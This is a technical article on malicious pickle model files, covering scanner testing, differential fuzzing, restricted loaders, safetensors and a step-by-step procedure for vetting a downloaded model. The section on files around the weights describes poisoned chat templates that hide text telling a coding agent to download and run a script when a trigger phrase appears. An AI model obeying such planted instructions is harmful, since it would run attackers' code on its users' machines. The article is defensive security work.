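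Python's tests of pickletools, *test pickletools*, are a good model for other kinds of damage. They include a missing STOP, a number or line of text that ends too soon, and a byte that matches no opcode, all of which stop genops. They also include an opcode that needs more values than the stack holds and a reference to a missing memo entry. Genops reads past these two faults, but they belong in the set because they can still make a scanner's own code fail.

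Many of Python's tests also list the opcodes that should appear before the error. A scanner test can likewise list the imports that the scanner must report.

Each damaged container should have only one fault, so that the tester can tell which fault caused a failure. The faults can include a wrong checksum, mismatched entry names, a misleading extension and a missing end. A ZIP archive keeps its directory at the end, so PyTorch will normally reject a truncated archive before reading the pickle. The test set also needs undamaged containers of less common kinds, such as TAR archives and compressed files, and ordinary ZIP containers with broken pickles inside.

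### Finding out whether the call ran

The tester has to load each file to find out what it does, because its label may be wrong or may not apply to the test machine. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tried their tool ModelShield on 84 files that Kellas and colleagues had collected as malicious. ModelShield loads a model and watches its effects on the computer. It missed 37 of the files, for these reasons:

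| Reason | Files |
|---|---|
| The file needed software packages that the test machine lacked | 5 |
| The payload needed Windows | 4 |
| The payload had an error or needed a missing file | 4 |
| The payload ran but did nothing that ModelShield counts as harmful | 23 |
| The file had no payload | 1 |

The loading test should use the same versions of Python and PyTorch as the scanner's users. It should also cover both of Python's loaders, since they can handle the same file differently. Import restrictions have to be off, or the loader may block the marked call and make a dangerous file look harmless.

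Loading tests should run only in an isolated virtual machine with no network connection, no passwords or access keys, and nothing of value on its disk. The marked call is harmless, but somebody may put the wrong file in the set, and a damaged length can make a loader request an enormous amount of memory. Restoring the machine to a clean state after each file prevents the effects of one test from being counted in the next.

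A separate process should start each load and end it after a fixed time. Ali and Case did this in their virtual machines, and limited each model's memory and the number of processes it could start. Scanners need a time limit too, because ModelAudit hung indefinitely on three of the malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face.

For each file, the tester records:

- whether the marked call ran, and how loading ended;
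- where the scanner stopped;
- the imports, errors and exit code it reported, and how many files it counted as scanned;
- the versions of the scanner, Python and the library that loaded the file.

Many scanners don't report where they stopped. The tester can estimate the stopping point by putting different dangerous imports at known positions in a file. The scanner must have got at least as far as the last import it reports.

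A harmless call is an unfair test of some tools. Of the 37 files that ModelShield missed, 16 only printed text, which it doesn't classify as an attack. For tools that classify files by their behaviour, the tester should check both the verdict and whether the tool recorded the call.

### Three separate counts

The test produces three main measures:

- The detection rate is the share of files with a working call in which the scanner reported the dangerous import.
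- The false alarm rate is the share of files without the call that the scanner reported as dangerous.
- The silent failure rate is the share of files with a working call for which the scanner reported neither a dangerous import nor an error.

The numbers in this table are invented. Three scanners each read 100 files in which the marked call runs and 100 files without it.

| Invented results | Scanner A | Scanner B | Scanner C |
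|---|---|---|---|
| **Call runs:** dangerous import reported | 90 | 80 | 100 |
| **Call runs:** only an error reported | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| **Call runs:** nothing reported | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **No call:** false alarm | 2 | 2 | 95 |
| **No call:** only an error reported | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **No call:** nothing reported | 98 | 95 | 5 |

C has the highest detection rate and B the lowest. But C also flags 95 of the 100 files that don't contain the call, so its users would soon ignore its warnings.

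The choice between A and B depends on what the pipeline does after a failed scan. A pipeline that fails closed would let through ten dangerous files with A and none with B, though B would make it hold three more harmless files. A pipeline that fails open would let through ten dangerous files with A and 20 with B. A buyer who knew only the detection rates, 90% for A and 80% for B, would choose A for both pipelines, even though B is the better choice for the one that fails closed.

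Silent failures are the hardest to notice because the scanner gives the same report as it would for a safe file. A tester can find them only by comparing that report with the result of loading the file.

A scanner test should count false alarms separately because malicious models are rare. Ali and Case ran four static scanners on 10,000 models from Hugging Face. Between them, the scanners flagged 565 models, and manual inspection confirmed eight as malicious, or about one in every 71 flagged.

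All three rates describe the test set, not the files on a hosting site. If a developer adds 50 variants of a fault that the scanner handles badly, the detection rate drops even though the scanner hasn't changed. Reporting the results for each kind of damage is therefore more useful than combining them into one score.

### Differential testing with PickleFuzzer

A test set like this covers only the faults that somebody thought of. Differential testing can find others by giving the same inputs to several programs that should behave alike and looking for differences. PickleFuzzer, which Applegate and Kellas presented in May 2026, does this with Python's C loader, its Python loader and pickletools.

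PickleFuzzer repeats three steps:

1. It generates a pickle of up to 20 random opcodes, with valid data for each, and adds STOP. It also picks random loading options, such as the text encoding.
2. It gives the pickle to all three programs and records whether each one raises an error. For the two loaders, it also records the final contents of the stack, metastack and memo.
3. It compares the records, and saves the pickle if some programs raised an error and others didn't, or if the loaders' contents differ.

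Random pickles can contain imports, so PickleFuzzer changes the loaders to fetch a substitute instead of the real function or class. The substitute is a function that does nothing, an empty class or an instance of that class. The import's name determines which one, so both loaders always get the same substitute. This makes the test safer and stops outside effects from causing false differences.

PickleFuzzer doesn't need a specification of the format because it counts any disagreement between programs as a finding, but this doesn't show which program is wrong. For example, *Change pickle code to base 10 for load_long and load_int*, a fix co-written by Serhiy Storchaka, resolved the disagreement over number bases by changing the loading code to match pickletools. The fix therefore takes effect on the computer that loads the model, which is another reason to test with the versions that users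 have.

Applegate and Kellas ran PickleFuzzer for a week on Python 3.13.0. It saved more than 42 million pickles that caused differing errors and 1,500 that left different contents in the loaders. These reduced to 13 distinct disagreements, all of which PickleFuzzer had found within the first six minutes. A separate 12-hour run with much larger inputs found a 14th.

Four of the 14 could let a malicious pickle get past a scanner. By the time the paper came out, Python's developers had fixed six of the 14, including three of those four.

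For comparison, a researcher who hadn't seen these results spent about 60 hours looking for disagreements by hand.

| | PickleFuzzer | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements found | 14 | 14 |
| Found by this method alone | 4 | 4 |
| Time to find them | Within 10 minutes of starting each run | About one every four hours |

PickleFuzzer was faster, but the comparison slightly overstates its advantage because the ten minutes exclude the work of writing it and sorting its results. It also missed four disagreements that the researcher found. Two required very large numbers, and two required an exact match between a length and the size of the pickle. One of the four could also get a file past a scanner.

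PickleFuzzer found nothing new in the rest of its week-long run. Applegate and Kellas acknowledge that it may be finding shallow faults and then making no progress. A developer would probably gain more from running it briefly on each new version of Python than from running it for another week.

PickleFuzzer generates only well-formed pickles, and adding damaged ones would not be enough to catch the nullifAI trick. When data is missing after a payload, both loaders and pickletools raise an error, so PickleFuzzer would find no discrepancy, even though the payload had run in both loaders. A test for broken pickles has to compare whether the marked call ran with whether the scanner reported it, so it needs a separate test set.

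### Fuzzing the scanners

PickleFuzzer tests the programs in Python that scanners rely on, but not the scanners' own code. Cisco built a separate tool with almost the same name, pickle-fuzzer, to test scanners directly. It tracks the stack and memo as it writes a pickle, so that each opcode is valid where it appears. Random bytes would mostly fail at once, before reaching a scanner's more complicated parts.

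Cisco first tried the tool on its own scanner and found two faults that could make the scanner crash or stop early. One involved a memo entry that didn't exist, and the other involved a type of value that the scanner couldn't store in its list of imports. Open-source scanners had similar faults. The scanners failed when they looked up the missing memo entry themselves, so the test set should include damage that genops reads past.

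Fickling 0.1.5 and Picklescan 0.0.32 fix the faults. Cisco lists no fix for ModelScan, the third open-source scanner it tested. Cisco also uploaded two sample files to Hugging Face. ClamAV marked them as suspicious, but some other scanners' results stayed "Queued" indefinitely. A tester should count a scan that never finishes as a failure, even if it produces no error.

Cisco's *Pickle Fuzzer* generates 10,000 valid pickles of 60 to 300 opcodes each by default, according to its documentation. It can also alter some of the data, for example by flipping bits. It can recreate the same files from a fixed starting number, which makes it useful for checking each new version of a scanner against the files that broke the last one.

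The documentation includes a sample test that loads every generated pickle and ignores any error. The test can reveal a loader crash, but it does not compare the loader with a scanner. It also executes whatever the random pickle contains, so it too belongs on an isolated machine.

### DITTO's comparison of scanners

Qin and colleagues, who developed DITTO, published the most detailed recent comparison of pickle scanners. DITTO finds the pickle by starting the ordinary loading function of PyTorch or another library, then intercepting the pickle before Python can run it. This avoids most differences between how the scanner and the loader read the container, if DITTO uses the same loading function as the user. DITTO then simulates the opcodes and records the dangerous imports and calls.

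A full record can be very long, so DITTO removes the routine steps, which shortens it by 89% on average. A language model reads the rest and judges whether the calls are a normal part of rebuilding the model.

The researchers tested DITTO and three other scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious files. They calculated each scanner's error rates only from the files it could read, so a malicious file it couldn't read did not count as a miss. The fourth column below shows an estimate, based on their figures, of how many of all 92 malicious files each scanner detected.

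| Scanner | Files it could read | Detection rate among malicious files it could read | Detected out of all 92 | False alarm rate among benign files it could read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 91.6% | About 76 (83%) | 4.9% |
| Picklescan | 98.3% | 100% | About 85 (92%) | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 98.8% | About 82 (89%) | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 100% | 92 (100%) | 0.7% |

Picklescan's perfect detection rate excludes seven malicious files that it couldn't read. These were in a TAR archive or in one of six compressed formats, and ModelScan and Fickling couldn't read them either. The comparison doesn't distinguish scans that reported an error from scans that silently skipped the file, so it doesn't show how often the scanners failed silently.

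DITTO's lead in avoiding false alarms is large enough to be convincing, but its developers chose the test files, including two malicious ones that use a weakness they discovered while designing DITTO. The result also depends on the language model. DITTO missed 24 malicious files when GPT-4.1-nano replaced the default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. According to Qin and colleagues, the 24 missed files were obvious demonstrations, such as a command that prints a message, and did no real harm. The GPT-4.1-nano version could therefore perform better against real attacks than it did in this test.

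The comparison has no category for damaged files. Its 92 malicious files are the seven in unusual containers, the two that use the new weakness, and 83 from the collection by Kellas and colleagues. An appendix includes code for one broken pickle, but the stated totals add up without it. Kellas and colleagues don't describe a group of damaged files either, though some of the files they collected from Hugging Face could be damaged. DITTO follows the opcodes in order, so it could in principle keep what it recorded before an error, but its 100% detection rate is not evidence that it does.

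Published results for the same scanner can also differ widely. Ali and Case report that Fickling detected two of the 84 files from Kellas and colleagues. Nearly all of those files are also in DITTO's comparison, where the figures from Qin and colleagues imply that Fickling detected about 82 of 92. Ali and Case say that Fickling failed on PyTorch archives and crashed on some opcodes, yet they also count it as flagging all 252 benign files. The two teams probably ran Fickling or scored its errors differently.

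The two studies' results for Picklescan differ less. Ali and Case report that it missed five of the 84 malicious files and raised false alarms on 6.3% of the benign ones. Qin and colleagues report no misses among the files Picklescan could read, but far more false alarms. They may have counted its "suspicious" results as alarms, while Ali and Case counted only "dangerous" ones. A useful test report therefore gives the exact command, the scanner version and the rule for counting each result as a pass or a failure.

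Some buyers will want more than one scanner. *Detecting AI Pickling* (Nice, 2026) compared pickletools, Fickling, ModelScan and Picklescan on clean and poisoned files, and found that some flagged too many harmless models while others missed payloads in certain formats. Nice concludes that relying on a single tool to pass or fail models is brittle. A second scanner helps only if it catches what the first one misses, so the buyer should run both on the same damaged files and count the dangerous ones that neither stops. If two scanners each fail silently on ten of 100 files, the pair could miss between zero and ten, and scanners that both use pickletools are more likely to miss the same ones.

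## Loading models without relying on a scan

A static scanner has to predict what the loader will do with a file, and that prediction can fail in many ways. People who load models can avoid depending on the prediction by choosing a format that holds no instructions, or by using a restricted loader, which refuses any import outside an allowlist while it reads the file.

### Checking imports during loading

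The ten-opcode pickle from the section on partial scans creates an empty OrderedDict, prints "hello" and then breaks. Suppose a restricted loader reads it with an allowlist that contains OrderedDict but not print.

| Position | What the opcode does | Ordinary loader | Restricted loader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Imports OrderedDict | Fetches it | Fetches it |
| 28 | Calls OrderedDict | Creates an empty dictionary | Creates an empty dictionary |
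| 29 | Imports print | Fetches it | Refuses and stops |
| 53 | Calls print | "hello" appears | Never gets here |
| 55 | Lacks its data | Raises an error | Never gets here |

The restricted loader stops 24 bytes before the call, so the damage at position 55 makes no difference. Damage before the import of `print` would only stop the loader sooner.

The same program checks and fetches the imports, so the scanner's stopping point, S, is always the same as the loader's, L. Checking and loading also can't differ in how they handle a file extension, a checksum or a number base.

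A restricted loader is still unsafe if its allowlist includes a function that can run code, because an attacker will use that function. Hugging Face once doubted the whole approach, writing that a custom loader "won't work" and citing an exploit from a security competition. That page is old and describes safetensors as an experiment, and later research is more encouraging. Kellas and colleagues discuss a study that found ways around hand-written allowlists. But if a loader forbids repeated lookups inside objects, as PyTorch's restricted loader does, the study's method is reduced to searching the allowlist by hand for something an attacker could use.

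### Safetensors

If a model is available in safetensors format, that is the version to use. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, a safetensors file consists of:

- eight bytes that give the length of the header;
- the header, written in the text format JSON, which gives the name, number type, shape and position of each table of weights;
- the weights themselves.

The safetensors format has no opcodes, imports or calls. A damaged safetensors file may fail to load, but it can't contain a payload that runs before the error. To run code, an attacker would need a bug in the loader.

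*Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for such bugs. Two consultants from Trail of Bits spent a week on the code and found ten problems, none of which they rated high severity. One of the more serious was that the library accepted extra data after the last table. An attacker could therefore make a file that one program would read as a safetensors model and another would read as a different model in another format. The format now requires the tables to fill the rest of the file without gaps, and Düzgün notes that the loader rejects a file with anything left over.

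Parsers can still disagree about what a file contains. For example, a header could list the same table twice. Hugging Face's library rejects such a file, but Dahlgren and colleagues found that most other JSON readers silently keep either the first entry or the last, so two programs could load different weights from the same file. This matters to anyone who tests a model in one program and uses it in another, but it doesn't make either program run code.

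Safetensors can't store custom Python objects, so the user needs a library that already has the code to build the model. Some models also aren't available in the format. In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face came only as pickles, according to Kellas and colleagues. The number has probably fallen since then. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes safetensors as the default format for sharing models on the site, and says that the safetensors developers are working with PyTorch's team to use it within PyTorch.

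A repository with safetensors weights can still contain pickles. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of recent language models that came with a pickle for the training settings. It is safest to download only the necessary files and, if the loading library has the option, to set it to accept only safetensors, since it may otherwise load a pickle instead.

### PyTorch's weights-only loading

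For a model that exists only as a PyTorch pickle, the next choice is weights-only loading, which uses a restricted loader inside torch.load. The loader accepts the functions and classes needed to rebuild ordinary weight tensors, along with some basic types, and can't import anything else while it reads the file.

PyTorch has used weights-only loading by default since version 2.6, unless a program supplies its own pickle module or turns the restriction off. The version matters because researchers have found serious flaws in the restricted loader:

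| PyTorch version | Weights-only loading |
|---|---|
| Before 1.13 | Not available |
| 1.13 to 2.5 | Off by default, and a malicious file can run code even when it is on |
| 2.6 to 2.9 | On by default, but a malicious file can corrupt memory |
| 2.10 and later | On by default, with both of these flaws fixed |

GitLab's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) records the first flaw, which allowed code to run despite the restriction. Ultralytics' *Community Notice* rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists 2.6.0 as the fixed version. Turning on weights-only loading, the usual advice, therefore did not protect people using older versions.

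Exploiting the second flaw didn't require a forbidden import. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, the loader let opcodes for changing dictionary entries act on objects that weren't dictionaries, and it didn't check that a table's declared size matched the data in the archive. An attacker could use these two faults to corrupt the program's memory and perhaps run code. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail*, the US government's entry on the flaw, confirms that version 2.10.0 fixes it.

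Cherny (2026), in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, also describes a mismatch between declared and actual sizes. PyTorch's security team closed that report in January 2026 as out of scope. Cherny doesn't name a fixed version, so it is unclear whether 2.10.0 fixes exactly the same case. PyTorch's documentation for version 2.13 still warns that memory corruption might be possible and that weights-only loading doesn't stop a file from exhausting the computer's resources.

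Even so, weights-only loading blocks the simple attack that most malicious pickles use, which is to import a dangerous function and call it. It would have blocked the reverse shells in the nullifAI models.

The restriction also blocks some harmless files. In *torch.load is being flipped to use weights_only=True by default in the nightlies*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki explained that files with ordinary tables of weights would still load, but files containing a whole saved model object would fail. NumPy arrays and custom kinds of table would have to be added to the allowlist.

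Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles and found that 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one file that weights-only loading would refuse. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times a month. But only 36 different imports caused all the refusals, so a company could review the ones it needs without much work.

PyTorch's error message names the import it refused. The function get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint lists the unapproved imports in a file without loading it. This static scan can miss types that the pickle builds during loading, but a miss does little harm because the loader will still refuse the import. If the user decides that an import is safe, safe_globals allows it for one part of a program, while add_safe_globals allows it until the program ends or clears the list. For a single file, safe_globals is the better choice.

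### Fickling's import check

Weights-only loading covers only torch.load. For programs that load pickles in other ways, Fickling's activate_safe_ml_environment function replaces Python's pickle loader with one that checks every import against an allowlist and raises an error if the import isn't on it. According to Fickling's PyPI page, programs should call this function before importing PyTorch, NumPy or any other library that uses pickle, presumably because a library may otherwise keep using the original loader.

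Trail of Bits built the list from the imports in 3,000 pickles from popular Hugging Face repositories. To be safe, an import must not be able to:

- run code, or cause code to run, in any form;
- read or change parts of an object;
- import other Python objects, or find ones that Python has already loaded;
- start another loader, even indirectly.

These rules are also useful to anyone adding an import to PyTorch's allowlist. They exclude getattr, for example.

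In Trail of Bits' test, Fickling caught every malicious file and accepted 99% of the clean ones. In the comparison by Qin and colleagues, however, it flagged nearly every clean file. The most likely explanation is that the two teams tested different parts of Fickling. Trail of Bits also took its clean files from the same site as the files used to build the list, which would favour the list. Users can best judge whether Fickling is practical by trying it on the models they actually load.

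Fickling's other safety functions, such as check_safety and fickling.load, analyse a pickle before Python loads it. They are static scans, even though a program may call them at the moment of loading, and they had several flaws in 2026:

- In February, GitLab's *GHSA-mhc9-48gj-9gp3* (2026) reported that all five of these interfaces passed files with certain dangerous calls if a BUILD opcode came after the call.
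- In March, OSV's *GHSA-wccx-j62j-r448* (2026) reported that always_check_safety left three of Python's loading functions unchecked. Version 0.1.9 fixed this.
- In July, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2150* (2026) reported that the analysis skipped its allowlist check for every import. Version 0.1.12 fixed this.

None of these entries lists activate_safe_ml_environment as affected. But the March flaw points to a general weakness of replacing Python's loader from outside, since the protection works only if it covers every function a program might use to load a pickle. Version 0.1.13 came out in November 2026, and there is no good reason to run an older one.

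### PickleBall's policy for each library

PyTorch and Fickling use one default list for all models. PickleBall, a research tool by Kellas and colleagues, creates a separate list for each library. A library's source code shows what kinds of object its models contain, so a benign model should need only the imports that rebuild those objects.

PickleBall reads the source code without running it:

1. It starts with the library's model class.
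2. If the class names a function for rebuilding its objects, PickleBall allows the loader to import and call that function. It then examines the types of the function's arguments.
3. Otherwise, it allows the loader to import the class. It then examines the class's subclasses and the types of the values that its objects hold.
4. It repeats this for each new class until there are none left.

PickleBall produces a list of allowed imports and a much shorter list of allowed calls. For flair, a library for analysing text, it allows 1,186 imports but only 62 calls. The flair models in the test used 34 imports and six calls, so the policy still allows far more than a benign file needs.

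PickleBall then replaces Python's loader and enforces the lists. If a pickle tries to import something that isn't allowed, PickleBall supplies a stand-in that does nothing, and raises an error only if something tries to use it. In the ten-opcode pickle, the error would come at position 53 rather than 29, but still before "hello" appeared. The delay lets harmless models load when their leftover training records refer to an unlisted class that is never used.

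The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries. A model counted as a success only if it loaded and gave the same result on a sample task as it did without restrictions.

| Library | Benign models | Loaded with weights-only | Loaded with PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
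| The other 11 libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| **Total** | **252** | **157 (62.3%)** | **201 (79.8%)** |

All 95 models that weights-only loading refused came from four libraries that save their own classes. Models from those libraries make up a large part of this test set, so 62.3% is a pessimistic estimate for PyTorch pickles in general. A better guide to PyTorch pickles in general is the share of pickle-only repositories with a refused file, which is 15.4%.

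Most of PickleBall's own failures were YOLO models, which refer to the same class by different names in different places. Two MeloTTS models loaded correctly but opened a second pickle while running, and PickleBall blocked an import in it. The block was a false alarm, but it shows that the protection extends to pickles that a program opens later.

Both PickleBall and weights-only loading blocked all 84 malicious models. This is good evidence that they stop the attacks people use now, but weaker evidence that they would stop an attacker who knows the allowlist, because the malicious files came from Hugging Face or were built to evade scanners. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that someone might combine allowed functions in a harmful way, but they knew of no such attack.

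Generating a policy took a median of 14 seconds, and enforcing it added a median of 1.75% to loading time compared with Python's slower, pure-Python loader. But the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before PickleBall could analyse them properly. PickleBall therefore makes most sense for a team that loads many models from one library, because setting it up is a lot of work for a single download.

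### Isolation

If a payload does run, isolation limits what it can read, change or contact. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) points out that an attacker doesn't know what environment the payload will run in, and that restricted permissions and controls on outgoing traffic can prevent severe damage. Cherny advises never loading an untrusted model on a system with production credentials. For one untrusted file, an isolated virtual machine like the one for scanner tests is a sensible choice. The user can disconnect it from the network once the model and its software are installed, so that a reverse shell can't reach the attacker. The machine should be disposable, have no shared folders that it can write to, and load the model from an ordinary user account. A container, a lighter form of isolation, is more convenient but shares the host computer's operating-system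 kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let the payload out.

Isolation on its own is better suited to a short job, such as inspecting or converting a file, than to running a suspicious model for months. Large models need graphics processors, which can be awkward to share with a virtual machine, and a model that serves customers needs some kind of connection. Even in isolation, a payload can stay in the running program and change the model's answers.

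### Old files and disabled protection

The main practical objection to restricted loading is that people will turn it off when it blocks a model they need. Sometimes a library has already turned it off. Kellas and colleagues found that flair disables weights-only loading because its models use custom classes. Someone who loads a flair model may therefore have no restriction on imports, even with an up-to-date PyTorch.

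For old files that contain a whole model object, PyTorch advises setting `weights_only` to False. Its error message warns that this can run arbitrary code and is only for files from trusted sources. But when PyTorch has just refused to load a model, the user still wants to load it, and the same message includes the setting that will probably work.

An administrator can override these choices by setting the environment variable TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD to 1, which makes every call to torch.load use weights-only loading, even if a library's code specifies otherwise. Some models will stop working, and someone will then have to review their imports or move them to an isolated machine. That seems a reasonable inconvenience on a computer that regularly handles strangers' files.

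Files other than the main model file can also be dangerous. Checkmarx's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data* describes a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's model library, whose training code loaded a file of saved random-number settings without enabling weights-only loading. With PyTorch versions before 2.6, a malicious copy of that file could run code.

Converting an old pickle to safetensors is a good long-term solution, but the converter first has to read the pickle. Dahlgren and colleagues found that the safetensors project's own conversion script did this with an unrestricted torch.load. The script's documentation correctly said that the new file couldn't contain code, but didn't warn that the old one could run code during conversion.

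The person converting the file should use weights-only loading if it works. If it doesn't, they can convert the file on an isolated machine and copy off only the resulting safetensors file. A payload could tamper with the weights during the conversion, but whoever made the malicious file could already choose its weights.

### The files around the weights

A format that holds no code protects only the step of loading the weights. None of the five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found relied on the loader to run a payload. The scan, on 26 November 2026, covered all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, of which 226,310 held GGUF files, according to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) breaks down the downloads:

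| Account | Models | Downloads | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | A trojan after the weights, and a chat template that makes the model print a command to unpack it |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | A chat template that tells a coding agent to download and run a script when the user types "What is" |

Five of 226,310 GGUF repositories is about one in 45,000. That is reassuring about these two methods, but it leaves out pickles and harmful Python files, so it doesn't estimate how many models on the site are malicious. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so 2,428 is the most users the five models could have reached through the site, not the number of infections.

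A chat template is a small program, but software such as llama.cpp runs it in a restricted engine that can't start other programs. So the attackers used templates that added hidden text to the conversation, and relied on the user, or an agent with command-line access, to run the command.

The safetensors loader would have rejected the files with a trojan after the weights, but it would not have stopped the hidden instructions in chat templates. A safetensors model keeps its chat template in a separate file, which can contain the same instructions.

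The timing of the Mir2k attack is another reason to tie any approval to one exact version. Faisal dates the two uploads to 22 and 24 November, and the attacker changed the templates on 26 November. Someone who read the templates on 25 November would not have found the command.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). One of the malicious files was still available that day from Ollama, another service for local models, where its page showed 173 downloads.

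Model repositories can also contain ordinary Python code, which Transformers runs only if the user sets trust_remote_code to True. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that JFrog found a model on 24 November whose configuration file pointed to code for stealing credentials. With the option on, this code ran before the library read any weights, and another model from the same operator had no weights.

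Users don't always make this choice themselves. Cherny found that NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit set the option to True in several of its import routines, so importing a model from Hugging Face ran any code that came with it.

Leaving the option off is necessary but has not always been enough. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* describes a flaw that let a model's configuration file run code even with the option set to False. Halo Security describes another flaw, in which the configuration of LightGlue, a type of image model, could override the user's setting. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found libraries that executed code placed in a model's metadata, though it had seen no malicious use of this by December 2025. Storing the weights in safetensors format would not have prevented the code from running in any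 of these cases.

### A procedure for one downloaded model

1. Record the repository's exact version and look through its list of files. Repeat the procedure after any update.
2. Update the software that will load the model, and leave trust_remote_code off. If the model can't run without code from its repository, look for a version that doesn't need it. Failing that, have someone competent read the code, and run it only on an isolated machine.
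3. If there is a safetensors or GGUF file, download that and the configuration files it needs, but no pickles. Go to step 7.
4. If there is only a pickle, scan it. Stop if the scanner finds a dangerous import, and fail closed if it can't finish. Otherwise, load a PyTorch file in version 2.10 or later with weights_only set to True. For other pickles, turn on Fickling's import check first. If the file loads, save the weights as safetensors for future use and go to step 7.
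5. If the loader refuses an import, leave the restriction on and compare the import with Trail of Bits' four rules. If it passes all of them, allow that import for this file alone and try again. If loading ends in any other error, treat the file as suspect until there is a harmless explanation.
6. If the import breaks a rule, or nobody can tell, choose another model. If there is no substitute, load the file on a disposable machine with no network connection or access keys, save the weights as safetensors, and copy out only that file.
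7. Read the chat template, if there is one, and look for commands, web addresses and instructions that depend on a particular phrase. Check a GGUF file for data after the weights with a tool such as Düzgün's gguf-radar, which doesn't run the model.
8. Give the model only the access it needs. If it controls an agent that can run commands, keep the agent on an isolated machine, and don't run a command the model prints without knowing what it does.
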